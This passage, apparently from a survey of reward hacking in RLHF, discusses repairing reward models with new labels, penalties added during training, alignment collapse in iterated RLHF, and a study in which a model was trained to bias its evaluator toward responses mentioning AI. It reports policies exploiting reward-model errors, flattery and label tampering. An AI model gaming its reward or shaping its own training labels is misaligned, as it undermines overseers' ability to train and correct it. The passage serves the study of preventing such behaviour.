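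A language model checked the responses for flaws in place of fresh human labeling, and the preferred ones also had to rank in the top quarter of the old reward model's scores. The new pairs may therefore repeat some of the old model's errors.

Changing the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent responses and could add one penalty for a flaw that the reward model seemed to favor. A second language model checked every response against the penalties, and the response lost half a point for each one that applied. The final MindEval result rose from 3.37 to 3.80, and a creative-writing benchmark rose from 54.8 to 60.5. The method can correct a flaw only after it has appeared, so replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as before until a penalty covered them.

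A correction may also stop working if training runs longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a glucose-monitoring task where developers had repaired the reward with feedback, but policies got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. In a pandemic simulation, however, longer training improved the policy.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining a reward model on a policy's outputs can reinforce the errors the policy exploits. In a simulation, they updated the reward model in each of 4,000 iterations, using exact labels of recent outputs. The policy moved towards the best action and then drifted away from it. This was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

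Exact labels can also fail to help in the earlier treatment example from Bastani and colleagues, where an analyst fits a straight line through the origin to a benefit that drops sharply beyond a strength of 0.9. Suppose the analyst refits the line to exact measurements at the current strength of 0.95, where the true benefit is 5. The new line predicts a benefit of 5.3 times the strength, which removes the overestimate at 0.95. But the line still slopes upwards, so the analyst next chooses a higher strength, where the true benefit is lower.

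Gauthier and colleagues propose lowering the reward for a response when the reward model overrates it, especially if retraining on that response would change its score a lot. They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with preference labels from another language model. The resulting policy won 63% of decided comparisons against ordinary iterated RLHF when the correction used those preferences directly, and 55% when it instead estimated the errors from successive versions of the reward model.

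### Errors that new labels repeat

New comparisons can also teach a reward model a preference that the labelers do not have. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that, for certain prompts, its better responses tended to mention AI. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.1%.

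When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the one with the word 77% of the time, and PPO then raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. Labels record which response is better but not why, so more pairs from the same policy would repeat the pattern. Hahm and colleagues found that iterated RLHF did not fully solve the problem without making responses worse. Comparisons between responses that differ only in whether they contain the word would be more informative.

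Some methods avoid collecting new labels by updating the reward model from its own scores. One baseline in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) treats the highest-scoring response in each group as better than the lowest-scoring one. If the reward model overrates flattery, this can teach it to overrate flattery even more. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) builds pairs from responses produced before and after each policy update. If such a method assumes that the later response is better, its labels will tend to be wrong once quality starts to fall. Errors can then build up from round to round, much as they do in Q-learning, and a target network might be useful.

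Human labels prevent this build-up. With enough of them, they also reduce noise and correct the scores of responses unlike the original comparisons, but they repeat the labelers' biases. If labelers overrate a worthless but flattering response by 1 point, its score will settle at 1 however many new labels they provide, and training will still favor it over an honest answer worth 0.5. Neither the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments nor the one Wolf and colleagues used could reveal such errors.
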